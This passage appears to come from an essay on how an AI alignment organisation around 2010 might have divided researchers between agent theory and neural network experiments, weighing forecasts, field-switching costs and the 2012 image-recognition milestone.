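Raising the probability from 10% to 35% would have moved only about one person in ten if early work on networks was nearly useless, but more than four in ten if it was moderately useful. A better forecast was therefore valuable mainly to people who also believed they could learn something from small networks. The work of Erhan, Bengio and colleagues suggests they could have learned something, although the three-point figure is only a guess.

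A sensible ten-person organisation in 2010 might have had five people working on the theory of ideal agents, two on experiments with neural networks, two on learning human preferences with any available method, and one on tracking progress. The last person would have followed Papert's advice to ask which tasks networks learn quickly, and recorded how their errors changed with network size and the amount of data. This division gives networks more staff than the 20% estimate alone would justify, because the organisation would also have learned from working with them whether to raise that estimate.

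Moving the theorists later would have made them less productive, at least at first. Another commenter in the 2020 discussion noted that changing fields can reduce a researcher's productivity for a long time. If theorists are only 60% as productive on networks, they should move only when work there is at least 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as valuable as their current work. Hiring people who already knew how to train networks would often have been better.

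The organisation could also have decided in advance which events would lead it to hire them, such as a neural network winning a major contest in recognising objects in ordinary photographs. One did in autumn 2012, more than three years before MIRI published its agenda for advanced machine learning.
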